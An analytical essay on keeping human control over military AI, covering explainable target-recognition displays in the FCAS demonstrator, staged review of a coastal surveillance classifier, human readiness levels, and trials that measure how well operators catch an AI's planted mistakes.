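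In the white paper's second situation, an aircraft monitors several square kilometres around a military camp. People and vehicles are so small in its images that the software can judge their type only roughly, from their size. The software reports a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people to the east, and notifies the guards. It gives a high score to "group of people", but "playing" and "running" score about the same, and "digging" scores only slightly lower. The display shows that more information is needed.

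The officer turns two ground cameras towards the events. One shows children playing, and the system recommends asking the local police to lead them away. The other shows armed people on a truck that has since turned towards the camp, and the system recommends stronger measures. The officer can act before any recommendation appears or wait for more information, and may have heard something over the radio that the system can't access.

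The most valuable function here is the second look from a ground camera, because it provides new evidence from a different angle, which an explanation of the first image cannot do. The explanations are also easier to use than heatmaps. The software shows bars for how much speed, direction and number of objects contributed to the threat estimate, and the officer can check all three on the map. A high bar for speed does not mean the vehicle is hostile, since an ambulance would produce the same bar.

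The white paper relies too heavily on clicks. A red warning blinks until the officer clicks on it, and the software logs the click as evidence that the officer was aware of the new information. But when several warnings are blinking, people will click just to make them stop, and the log will then make it easier to blame them for something they never took in. The officer's answer to a question about the contact, or a record of what the officer did next, would be better evidence.

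The third situation takes place in a town beside a demilitarised zone. A reconnaissance vehicle watches from high ground, and the operator talks to AI assistants in chat windows. One reports that an enemy armoured vehicle has left the zone and stopped beside a school. The operator asks whether the vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant answers that it is not, because of the school. A second assistant is following a convoy on a bridge. It reports that the convoy will become an eligible target after passing a certain point, and later reports that the convoy has passed it. The operator checks this and approves the target. At the school, the first assistant detects movement and recommends sending a drone, whose software identifies wounded soldiers from their posture. The assistant cites the rules that protect children and the wounded, with page numbers.

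Chat is quick to read, and the page numbers are a good idea. But "eligible target" combines several judgements. The vehicles must be hostile, they must be where the map shows them, and the system must have found the right rule and applied it correctly. If each of three steps were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 86 per cent of the time. The drawn screens give percentages for the type of vehicle but none for its eligibility. An operator would be better off seeing each finding separately, with its uncertainty, along with the wording of the rule.

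Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB recognise part of this problem. They suggest a language model that retrieves the relevant rules from a database, but warn that outdated or wrong documents could lead to inappropriate suggestions. Their conclusion that explanation methods can support users "substantially" is still a design hypothesis for all three situations.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

A simulation that people can operate should be able to provide better evidence than drawings. Airbus commissioned one for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a German, French and Spanish plan for a fighter aircraft, accompanying drones and a "combat cloud" that would connect them and fuse their data. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021) names Koch's institute and the company DMI Solutions as the developers, with former fighter pilots among the advisers. The simulation was meant to lay the foundations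 for certifying FCAS and approving it ethically, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*.

In Koch's 2022 design, users search for targets through a drone's sensors. Comparing their results with and without AI support would show what the support adds. When the AI marks an object, the user can open a confirmation dialogue before calling it hostile. The dialogue offers a magnified image with the decisive parts highlighted, further data sources with the contribution of each kind of sensor, and a check against the rules of engagement where fixed rules allow one. Koch wants to stop soldiers from confirming recommendations merely on trust.

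The dialogue is optional, so a hurried operator will skip it, perhaps most often when it is most needed. Making it compulsory would take up time on obvious cases, but a programme could require it only when sources conflict or the object is unfamiliar.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the user watches an artificial video, taken from an Airbus pilot-training simulator, of military vehicles among civilian buildings. Airbus's recognition software marks possible air-defence systems. Three buttons let the user confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation, and a LIME heatmap shows which parts of the image mattered to the detection. The developers needed a method like LIME because Airbus supplied the recognition software as a black box, which they could not look inside.

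*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* raises the question of whether human control can ever amount to more than pressing a green or red button at the last second. The third button, "Investigate further", matters because it is a real alternative to both, provided that the operator has time and another sensor to investigate with. The demonstrator, as Osswald and colleagues describe it, has only one video, so it cannot show which sensor most influenced the result.

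All three buttons also apply to objects the software has already found. Koch noticed this gap in 2022, writing that leaving target designation to AI alone might be open to criticism, or even unethical. An operator who spots a launcher without a box around it needs a way to add it, and one who spots a school bus needs a way to mark it as protected before the software proposes it as something else.

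This scenario is hard for heatmaps. In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, slides from March 2023, Koch and Grohs make the target an SA-22, a Russian truck-mounted air-defence system. Its crew may cover the weapons with a tarpaulin, and many civilian trucks look similar, as do some of the operator's own army's. A heatmap that highlights a covered load cannot show the operator what is under the cover. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), from the project's ethics working group, acknowledges that camouflage can deceive the recognition software. Koch and Grohs also put the time from the SA-22's acquisition of a target to launch at four to six seconds, so a drone within range may be shot down while the operator studies the dialogue. The drone carries no crew, however, and a commander might reasonably prefer losing it to letting an operator guess.

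The demonstrator has so far produced discussion but no published measurements of how people perform with it. It records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report neither those reactions nor any comparison of work with and without AI. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) record a debate about the demonstrator in which participants asked whether an AI has to understand a legal rule or only behave in line with it. The simulation may well have helped them reach this question, which is useful for a working group, but the debate doesn't show whether operators with the heatmap confirm fewer civilian trucks.

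At that stage the developers had a version 2.0, and Koch and Grohs proposed an extension that would collect feedback from the German Air Force in an FCAS prototyping laboratory. In July 2024, Koch wrote in *Information Fusion for Defence* that the project had examined only how operators observe and interpret a situation, not yet how they decide and act. For those steps he wants software that immediately checks which options are lawful, warns soldiers if they choose an unlawful one, and estimates the consequences of each option, including the uncertainties. The warning would reverse the usual arrangement, because the machine would be checking the person. To be useful, it would have to show the rule and the facts it relied on, because otherwise a soldier who knew better could not safely overrule it.

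The aircraft for which Airbus commissioned all this is no longer a joint project. Germany left the common fighter in June 2026, and President Macron confirmed the end of the joint aircraft and engine in July (UA.News, *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*). The companies could not agree on who would control the work. Germany plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan or back a European one led by Airbus. The existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*).

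Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* cites a German official who expects the combat cloud to survive as the core of a "European system of systems". The cloud would fuse data from many aircraft and drones, so it is the part of FCAS where operators will most need to see which reports are echoes. Koch's institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, has meanwhile continued related work. Its *NIMBUS* describes a study of how operators could direct several uncrewed systems through one interface without being overloaded. By 2025 the study had produced an interaction concept, a model of roles and automation, and its own demonstrator.

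## How should a research and development programme be reviewed at each stage?

Besides the demonstrator, Koch recommended in 2022 that analyses of technical controllability and personal accountability accompany defence projects visibly and verifiably from the start. He thinks politicians and the public would otherwise be unlikely to accept the cost and upheaval that military AI brings.

A coastal surveillance system might use a camera and a classifier that alerts an operator to suspicious boats. To analyse controllability, reviewers check whether, even in fog, people can predict and limit what the classifier does and switch it off. To analyse accountability, they check who chose the alert threshold, the training images and the number of operators, and whether those people had the authority and information to choose well. A project can pass one analysis and fail the other. For example, a general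 may accept responsibility for a classifier whose behaviour in fog nobody has measured, or engineers may know that behaviour exactly while nobody has accepted responsibility for the boats the classifier will miss.

Koch wants philosophers, lawyers, military chaplains, commanders and soldiers to help develop the criteria, and he compares the process to quality assurance in industry. He expects simulations, real-life tests and third-party audits before a system enters service. His research organisation, Fraunhofer, still takes this approach in *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, which aims at "ethical and legal compliance by design" early in development. But Koch does not specify when reviewers should look at a project, what would count as failure, or who could stop the work.

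### Three models of a system's life

Lifecycle models help determine when to review a programme. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. It uses nine stages proposed by an IEEE research group: pre-development; research and development; procurement; testing; training and human-system integration; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement.

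For research and development, the toolkit advises teams to record the limits of their training data, such as the region it covers, who selected and labelled it, and whether an enemy could have tampered with it. Teams should also make sure that people read the record. For example, someone buying a camera for use in the Gulf needs to know if every training image shows the Baltic in summer. The toolkit also recommends that users help design the display, which should show when the system is failing and avoid nudging operators towards one answer. Designers should build in ways for people to intervene, in proportion to the risks that decision-makers assessed before development began.

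Eleven of the toolkit's 49 stage-by-stage practices belong to that earliest period, more than to any other. The AutoPractices Project argues that early choices limit what people can do later, so a commander may have less freedom than they suppose. That is plausible, and the alert threshold is a good example. But the practices are the views of experienced people, and the toolkit reports no test of whether teams that follow them build better systems. The order of the stages could also mislead, because training and human-system integration come fifth, after testing. The toolkit stresses that stages overlap, but a manager who read the list as a timetable would not start thinking about operators until the display was finished.

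A second model can be used to identify who is missing from a review. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies it to military surveillance drones. The model has three layers, and control can be exercised at each one before, during and after deployment. The examples below follow those of Boardman and McNeish.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
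|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review, standards | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Checking whether the policy worked |
| People and organisation | Training, division of work between person and machine | Operating procedures, a record of who is accountable | Analysis of incidents, review of training |
| Technology | Tests, quality of training data | Monitoring, rapid retests after retraining | Use of collected data to improve the next version |

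Programmes can fill in the grid for their own system and look for empty cells. For example, if no outside body monitors the camera while it is in use, reviewers will later depend on the unit's own account of what happened. A full grid is only weak evidence of a good programme, though, because a cursory one-page training plan fills its cell as well as a good plan does.

What operators learn at sea must also reach the people who wrote the rules. The AutoPractices Project recommends that users report what they learn to developers and decision-makers. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, builds its whole model around such feedback. Its four loops, from slowest to fastest, are governance, design, development and operation. Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones and receives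 feedback from them. If operators find that a permitted use of the camera causes repeated mistakes with refugee boats, their report may lead to changes in the display, the training or the rule that permitted the use.

Heijnen and colleagues also warn developers not to settle moral questions in the code when the design has left them open. A programmer who has to choose a default alert threshold and finds no guidance should send the question back to the design team. This works only if someone there has time to answer. The researchers admit that the approach relies on cooperation and openness, which are rare in practice, and that outside participants may lack money or fear losing their independence.

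### Human readiness levels

A programme that has used these models still needs a short way to report progress to its managers. Technology readiness levels do this for equipment, and human readiness levels do it for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. The American National Standards Institute approved the human readiness scale as a standard in September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), one of whose engineers helped develop the scale.

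The two nine-step scales run in parallel. At level 4, for example, engineers show that a component works in the laboratory while specialists in human performance model the operator's work, test parts of the task and compare possible designs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, level 8 calls for the completed hardware and software and representative users. Level 9 requires successful use across the full range of operating conditions, with systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together.

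A system can score high on one scale and low on the other because the two scales rely on different evidence. A coastal camera that its developers have operated for months in its real setting can reach technology level 7, but its human level is still 4 if ordinary operators have only tried parts of the task in a laboratory. The US Army had this problem with one technology, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Its developers had not fully analysed the users' tasks, had made key functions hard to use, had set no requirement that soldiers be able to carry it, and had neglected users' physical and mental limits. When the two levels differ, reviewers should base the next step on the lower one.

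*Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, 2024) explains that the scale uses a standard set of questions to reach one number. *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) points out that the standard does not say how to produce the evidence for the answers. It relies on policies that an organisation already has. Reviewers need to see the answers behind the number, because two programmes could claim level 6 on very different evidence and, like any single score, the number cannot show that the day watch copes well while the night watch does not.

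Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, report that the US Department of Defense was adopting the standard. Retraining a classifier changes the mistakes it makes, so the programme should then lower its human readiness level until representative users have worked with the new version.

### Australia's tools and their first uses

Researchers in Australia have turned similar ideas into forms that a project team can fill in. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which is not official policy, reports on a Canberra workshop of 104 people from 45 organisations. The workshop produced 20 topics under five questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions. The workshop's organisers added three tools.

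The simplest review method is a checklist of six tasks. A team describes the military setting, explains which decisions the AI supports, explains how the AI works with operators and what prevents misuse, names the ethical framework, brings in experts, and plans suitable tests. The checklist is a good agenda for a first meeting, but it has no pass marks, so a team can complete every item and still have a bad system.

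The risk matrix is more demanding. Each row lists an activity, the ethical topic it addresses, the risk of neglecting it, the planned actions, a timetable, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. The team has to estimate the risk "to the project objectives", but the worst mistakes may barely threaten those. If the coastal camera labelled a boat full of refugees as an attacker, the passengers could be killed and the project might still continue. The matrix needs a separate column for harm to people.

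Larger programmes need a third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, if their ethical risk exceeds a threshold that Devitt and colleagues do not specify. The contractor must describe where the AI will operate, how the contractor will control its subcontractors, and at which design milestones it will test whether the equipment suits its users' abilities, skills and training. Defence officials can use the plan in a legal weapons review. As a contract document, the plan would have more force than a checklist. However, the published version is only a draft, and the contractor who writes the plan also has an interest in delivering the product.

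The case study *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of Athena AI, a classifier that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury to identify people and objects that soldiers must not attack. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios with difficult decisions, and outside experts reviewed them. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists then worked with the developers on a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months, taking into account the network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. It also goes through its risk matrix at every milestone and decides whether each risk has gone, needs more work or needs watching.

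This is a serious process, and it began in the project's first year. Roberson and colleagues conclude that it created a genuine culture of ethics, but they are poor judges of that, since one of them works for Athena AI and most of the others work for the research centre that helped design its ethical framework. The project's good experience with the Australian tools is not an independent test either, because some of the project's own methods went into them. At the time, government scientists were still evaluating how people perform with Athena, and the article gives no error rates. A particular question for that evaluation is whether operators take the absence of a warning as permission to attack when the classifier marks nobody.

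The second case is more critical. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined command system based on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, a task that would normally take about 68 people. The researchers asked what could go wrong if armed forces put a similar system into service.

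An accuracy test would have missed the problems found in the system. Future versions may measure the operator's stress and show less information when stress is high. If the hidden information was vital, it is unclear whether the operator should be held responsible for the decision. The system also offers a fixed menu of manoeuvres, so an operator may see a better option and be unable to order it. And because four countries built the parts, nobody could test every interaction between them. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes prefer a slower or less accurate algorithm if it better fits how people ought to make the decision.

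The study team recommended policies on accountability, training and data for the defence organisation as a whole. They could not thoroughly check which policies already existed, so some of the gaps they identified may not have been real. They used parts of the checklist but neither the matrix nor the assurance plan, and they asked for a guidebook, a glossary and a quick way to rate which of the 20 topics matter most for a given system. The whole study took the equivalent of about three months' full-time work by one person, which is little effort for a list of faults in a system that has not yet been built.

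### Tracing the training data

Athena's developers can trace every network back to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used in training. Koch asks for the same in his interview with Dickmann. He wants to extend the V-model, a software engineering scheme that pairs each design step with a matching test, to cover who is responsible for the training data and how the team protects that data from contamination. A reviewer can read the instructions in ordinary software, but much of a classifier's behaviour comes from its training examples, so a reviewer has to be able to examine those.

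For the coastal camera, the record for each image should show when and where it was taken, which sensor was used, who labelled it, whether anyone altered it, and which versions of the classifier were trained on it. If the navy discovered that one contractor had labelled 600 fishing boats as patrol boats, engineers could use these records to quickly list the affected versions and the units that use them, rather than having to suspect every version.

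The record also helps reviewers identify tests that are too easy. If a team makes four altered copies of each image before dividing the collection at random, as Breitinger and colleagues did, and puts 80 per cent of the images into training, the chance that all four relatives of a test image stay out of training is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, so the classifier has been trained on a close relative of about 99.8 per cent of its test images. A reviewer cannot detect this overlap from the final score alone, but will notice it at once if the record lets them sort the images by their original.

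Operators' labels need special care when they are reused as training data, because operators may confirm a classifier's mistakes. In Patton and colleagues' experiment, people followed the aid in 71 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. If a classifier mislabels 10 boats in 100 and operators let errors through at that rate, about seven of the 100 new labels will be wrong, and retraining will reinforce those mistakes. The record should therefore show whether the operator saw the machine's answer before giving a label.

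Good records cannot make data suitable. A perfectly documented collection of Baltic boats is still the wrong collection for the Gulf.

### Five gates for a coastal camera

The sequence below combines these models and tools and is not any country's official procedure. At each gate, reviewers can let the work continue, change it, send it back to an earlier gate or stop it.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who must be present | What would stop or change the work |
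|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Whose decision will the camera improve, and how? | Analysis of the operator's task; estimated alerts in the busiest hour; comparison with radar or more lookouts | Operators, a commander, a lawyer, a sensor engineer | Nobody can name the decision, or a simpler method would do |
| 2. Data and prototype | Do the data match this coast, and can operators understand the display? | Record of the data; results for each type of boat and for empty sea; sessions with a mock-up | Operators, the data manager, the display designer, an outside data specialist | Missing types or seasons, related images in training and test, displays that people misread |
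| 3. Simulator | Do operators make better decisions with the system than without it? | Complete simulated watches that include wrong labels, missed boats and breakdowns | Operators from the units, independent testers, the owners of the requirements | Operators miss more boats than before, or approve alerts without checking |
| 4. Field trial | Do the results hold with real weather and ordinary crews? | Logs from silent running, then from supervised use | The commander who will use it, operators, maintainers, a lawyer | Failure in some conditions limits the permitted use; unexplained failure sends the work back |
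| 5. Fielding and updates | Is the system in use still the one that passed? | Version history, monitoring, incident reports, results of retests | Operators, maintainers, the data manager, someone with authority to withdraw it | Performance below an agreed limit leads to the previous version, a pause or retirement |

At the first gate, the concept review, a simple calculation can save years. Suppose the camera will pick out 6,000 possible objects in its busiest hour, including waves and birds, and one operator can check 42 alerts in that time. The false-alarm rate then has to stay below 0.7 per cent. If similar classifiers achieve only 2 per cent, the camera will raise 120 false alerts and the navy will need three operators. It can pay for them, look for a better classifier or drop the idea before anyone has written any software. Gaetjens and colleagues' study is a good model for the rest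 of the evidence.

The lawyer attends at this early stage because some legal problems depend on the system's purpose, and no later test can remove them. Roberson and colleagues note that legal weapons reviews typically come late in a purchase, when redesign is expensive.

**Data and prototype.** The team can study operators before it has a working classifier. A colleague in the next room can play the classifier by sending labels, some of them wrong, to a mock display. If operators mistake "Unfamiliar" for "Harmless", the designer can change the wording the same day. Meanwhile, the data specialist checks whether the data are missing anything, such as pictures of empty sea, which Breitinger and colleagues' simulated test lacked.

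Reviewers should judge evidence of technical performance separately from evidence of how well operators can use the system, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. For example, an excellent classifier does not make up for a display that operators misread.

**Simulator.** Testers should compare operators alone, operators with the system, and the system alone. Koch's demonstrator was designed for the first two. Testing the system alone helps to find the cause of a poor result, because people sometimes do worse with an aid than they would by always following its advice. If the operators are less accurate than the software they supervise, more training images probably won't help, and the team should look at the display, the operators' training or the division of work.

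The trial should also include switching the classifier off in the middle of a watch, since an enemy may disable it. The owners of the requirements have to set the pass marks before the trial, because afterwards they will find it hard to resist choosing marks that the system already meets. The number of watches and operators needed is a statistical question.

The AutoPractices Project calls for independent audits and warns governments against relying only on results from the supplier or allies. Its contributors also worry about ethical and legal checklists that merely help a project deliver on time. The project therefore states that testing may lead to a decision not to deploy.

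In the field trial, the classifier should first run silently, recording what it would have reported while the usual watch works without seeing its labels. The team compares the classifier's records and the watch's reports with what radar and patrol boats establish. The classifier's mistakes harm nobody during this period, and the comparison shows whether salt on the lens or low winter sun causes errors that did not appear in the simulator. Silent running does not show how operators respond to the labels, so a period of supervised use has to follow, with ordinary crews on their normal shifts. Real attackers will probably not appear during the trial, so the navy has to send its own boats to play the part. It should vary them so that the classifier cannot pass by recognising one particular boat.

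A trial usually gives mixed results. A camera, for example, may work well in daylight at ranges of up to five kilometres but badly at dusk. The reviewers can approve it only for daylight use within that range, with an expiry date, if the commander accepts the restriction and the display shows operators when it applies.

**Fielding and updates.** Review at the last gate has no set end, so the reviewers meet at fixed intervals, as Athena's team does every six months, and whenever something important changes.

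### What reopens a review

A change can invalidate earlier evidence even if the camera looks the same. The AutoPractices Project calls for reviewing and testing a system again after changes to its training data or architecture. Boardman and McNeish add changes in policy, radical changes in the operating environment, and connection to other systems. The other changes in this table, and the advice on where to resume, follow from the five gates.

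| Change | What it may invalidate | Where to resume |
|---|---|---|
| New training data or network design | Accuracy for particular boats, and operators' sense of when to trust a label | Data and prototype, then a short simulator session |
| New alert threshold or fewer operators | The operators' ability to check every alert | Simulator |
| New coast, season or enemy tactic | The match between the data and what the camera sees | Data and prototype, then field trial |
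| Connection to another system | Independence of sources, and knowledge of who controls what | Simulator, with both systems running |
| New law, policy or purpose | The reasons for approving the system | Concept |
| Serious error or near miss | Whatever evidence failed to predict it | The gate that accepted this evidence |

A classifier should be reviewed after retraining even when the new version seems better. Suppose a test set contains 900 fishing boats, 60 ferries and 40 fast attack boats. The old version labels 855, 57 and 36 of them correctly, or 94.8 per cent overall. The new version labels 882, 57 and 28 correctly, or 96.7 per cent, but it gets 12 attack boats wrong instead of four. Operators who have learned to rely on the classifier for attack boats will probably notice late, because people's estimates of a system's reliability lag behind sudden changes.

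A new purpose is easy to overlook because the software may not change. Roberson and colleagues report that their records made possible uses of Athena beyond its original scope. A classifier that passed review as a way of protecting civilians would need another review before anyone used it to find targets, because missing a civilian would then have different consequences.

Changes to settings can also go unnoticed. A crew normally configures an autonomous vehicle before a mission, and somebody can check the configuration then. Heijnen and colleagues point out that a classifier on an always-on sensor has no pre-mission stage for this check. They want designers to define in advance what counts as configuration. For the coastal camera, that should include moving the camera, changing the threshold and adding a label.

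Reviewing every stage may take too long when a system changes often. If engineers update the classifier every week and a review takes six weeks, the reviewers will always be judging a version that the units no longer use. Boardman and McNeish accept that armed forces will sometimes have to redesign and retest a system quickly in the field, and they list rapid reassessment during operations among the problems that still need work.

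A programme can reduce the problem by agreeing at the fourth gate which changes count as small. A small update would go through an automatic test on fixed cases and a brief session with operators, and the unit would keep the previous version ready. Larger changes would return to a gate. Each update has to be compared with the version that passed the field trial, as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, if each update is allowed to lower the detection rate by one percentage point, ten updates could take it from 95 per cent to 85 without failing a test. Secret cases also need to be added to the test from time to time, or developers will gradually fit the classifier to the fixed ones.

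Some systems keep learning while in use, which AutoPractices Project calls online learning. Such a system may differ by the next day from the version that passed the review. The toolkit recommends closer monitoring and further reviews before and after deployment. There is rarely a good reason to accept the extra risk for a coastal camera, because engineers can collect new images during use, check the labels ashore and release a new version that stays fixed until the next update.

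Reviews continue until the system is retired, and sometimes afterwards. In the toolkit's last stage, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts compares what happened in use with the risks people had expected, and decides whether to keep, update, pause or discontinue the system. When the camera is retired, its images may be used in a successor, so the record of them has to be kept. After years of alerts, some operators may have lost the habit of searching the sea for themselves, and the navy should check for this before it switches the classifier off.

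## How can people and AI be tested together?

A classifier can label 97 per cent of ships correctly while its operators do not know which 3 per cent are wrong. Testing the network alone cannot show whether a system meets a requirement that operators recognise nine in ten doubtful distances, because that depends on what the operators notice.

The way software displays its results can change how well people perform with it, and measuring the software's accuracy alone would not reveal this effect. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched medical images with software that marked suspicious areas. They missed 32 per cent of the cancers when the software displayed its marks one way and 21 per cent when it displayed them another way, with no increase in false alarms.

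The kinds of mistakes a classifier makes also matter. Suppose two classifiers are each right 95 per cent of the time. One mistakes waves for boats, an error an operator can see at a glance. The other mistakes attack boats for fishing boats at a range where nobody could tell them apart. Operators will correct most of the first classifier's mistakes and few of the second's.

### Three arms

Testers can find out what operators gain from a classifier by running the same recorded contacts through three arms: operators alone, the classifier alone, and operators using the classifier. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a test system that makes this comparison. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), experts would use the system to assess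 performance, workload and usability in all three arms, and it would simulate failing networks. The announcement requires testers to find out whether the team does better than either people or AI alone, as Peck reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

To keep the comparison fair, operators in the first arm use their current radar and binoculars. Each operator works in both human arms, but on different recordings so that nobody sees the same boat twice. Half of them start with the classifier so that practice does not favour one arm. In the third arm, which has no operators, engineers replay the recordings through the classifier at the alert threshold the operators had and count every alert as a report.

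The operators in a test should be the people who will do the job. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for testers to assess training on representative users, excluding engineers, contractors and hand-picked ("golden") crews. The gap between cadets and civilians in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the choice of operators can change the results a great deal.

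Operators' preparation also affects the results of a trial. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares how different ways of familiarising people with an AI teammate affect team performance and situational awareness in a surveillance simulator. If operators in a trial receive two days' instruction, the result applies only to crews who will receive the same instruction.

Test watches should last as long as real ones and include radio calls and an hour at the maximum alert load. An operator who checks every alert carefully for 20 minutes may stop doing so in the third hour.

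Some programmes need more than three arms because they have several ways to divide the work. In *Underwater threat recognition*, Lopera Tellez (2019) tested different combinations of people and software on sonar images from mine-hunting exercises off Belgium. The organisers had placed targets on the seabed, so the researcher had known objects to look for. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) describes one combination, in which a map of seafloor difficulty determines whether a person or the computer examines an image. Both papers conclude that the operator should remain an integral part of the process. However, the same operators and software might do better or worse if the work were divided differently.

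### Planted errors

A good classifier makes too few mistakes for a short test to show whether operators catch them. To estimate the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points, testers need roughly 100 mistakes. If 99 per cent of alerts are right, collecting that many takes 10,000 alerts, or 238 hours of watch at 42 alerts an hour. If testers alter the output so that 5 per cent of alerts are wrong, it takes 48 hours.

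Operators who see the AI make a mistake every half hour will be more suspicious than operators who see one a week. Part of the trial should therefore keep the AI's natural error rate and add a single planted mistake late in a long watch. This part needs many operators because each one supplies only one result.

Testers should deliberately include cases where the software misses a boat, as well as wrong labels and false alarms. An operator can catch a wrong label by checking what the software has marked, but has to search everything else to find a missed boat. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) includes an experiment in which 33 people judged a system that performed perfectly in some sequences, missed people in others, and both missed people and raised false alarms in a third set.

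The planted errors must also be believable. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to test whether screeners find them. At the European airport in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners found 88 per cent of the inserted weapons. With help from 51 screeners, the researchers checked a sample of 600 images to see how often they contained artefacts or implausible scenes. If screeners can recognise an inserted weapon by its edges, the 88 per cent overstates how many real weapons they would find. For a coastal camera, the best planted errors are mistakes the classifier has made on other recordings.

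Planting artificial signals can change the behaviour that testers want to measure. In the experiments reported in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, people watching sonar received such signals and feedback on their performance. They detected targets sooner, spent more time looking at the display, and raised modestly more false alarms. The benefit generally grew with time on watch, and an experiment with trained sonar operators confirmed it.

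That is a good reason to plant signals on real watches. It also means a crew tested this way may perform better than it would on an ordinary watch, so testers should withhold feedback until the trial is over.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, also propose planting mistakes in an AI's output during normal work, as companies do when they send staff fake scam emails. They recognise that a drill may do harm if it coincides with an emergency, and they would never run one in live nuclear command and control. Drills may also make people anxious or teach them to reject good advice, so users need debriefing afterwards. For armed sensing systems, I would confine drills to simulators and to shifts when a second crew can see the unaltered picture.

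### What to measure

| Measure | How testers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Share of hostile contacts reported, and share of harmless contacts reported as hostile | Either rate improves if operators simply report more, or fewer, contacts |
| Correct reliance | Share of the AI's right answers that operators keep | Operators who accept everything score 100% |
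| Wrong reliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that operators keep | Operators who reject everything score 0% |
| Decision time | Seconds from the contact's appearance to the operator's report | A good average can hide a few very slow decisions |
| Workload | Ratings after the watch, and performance on a second task such as answering the radio | A watch feels easy to someone who has stopped checking |
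| Awareness of the situation | Questions about the contacts during unannounced pauses | Self-ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge |
| Ability to predict the system | Operators say what the software will do with a new contact before they see its answer | Easy contacts give high scores to people who don't know the system's limits |

The last two rows are easy to leave out because the software does not log them, but a log of approvals is poor evidence of control. Fraunhofer VVS's *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems* argues that effective control requires a person to understand and judge the entire situation, and that a yes-or-no decision on an AI's proposal is not enough. Boardman and McNeish also include the ability to predict the system among their six dimensions of control.

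### When the pair beats the operator but not the AI

In this invented trial, 20 operators each judge 50 boats without the classifier and another 50 with it, so both conditions cover the same 1,000 boats. The column for AI alone shows the score for the answers operators saw, including the planted mistakes.

| | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile boats reported, of 100 | 70 | 90 | 82 |
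| Harmless boats reported as hostile, of 900 | 90 | 27 | 45 |
| Total errors | 120 | 37 | 63 |

The classifier almost halved the operators' errors, but they would have made even fewer by accepting all its answers. A second table shows why. In that table, keeping the AI's answer includes not reporting a boat when the AI raised no alert.

| | Operators kept the AI's answer | Operators overruled it |
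|---|---|---|
| AI right (963 boats) | 925 | 38 |
| AI wrong (37 boats) | 25 | 12 |

The operators corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 38, which accounts for the 26 extra errors. Correct reliance was 96 per cent and wrong reliance was 68 per cent.

A reviewer should conclude that the aid is better than present practice on boats like these, but that the operators are not yet an effective check on it. If the requirement was that operators catch at least half of the AI's mistakes, the system fails, because they caught 12 out of 37. The team should find out what the 38 correct answers that operators overruled have in common, such as a confusing label or a type of boat that operators believe the classifier gets wrong.

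The reviewer should not conclude that the navy can do without operators. The AI did better on recordings from a working camera, with no enemy trying to fool it. It also cannot be held accountable for the result, which was Koch's reason for having a responsible person. This pair fails the Defense Innovation Unit's standard. I think that standard is a good target, but failing it should not mean automatic rejection, because a programme could meet it by choosing a worse classifier.

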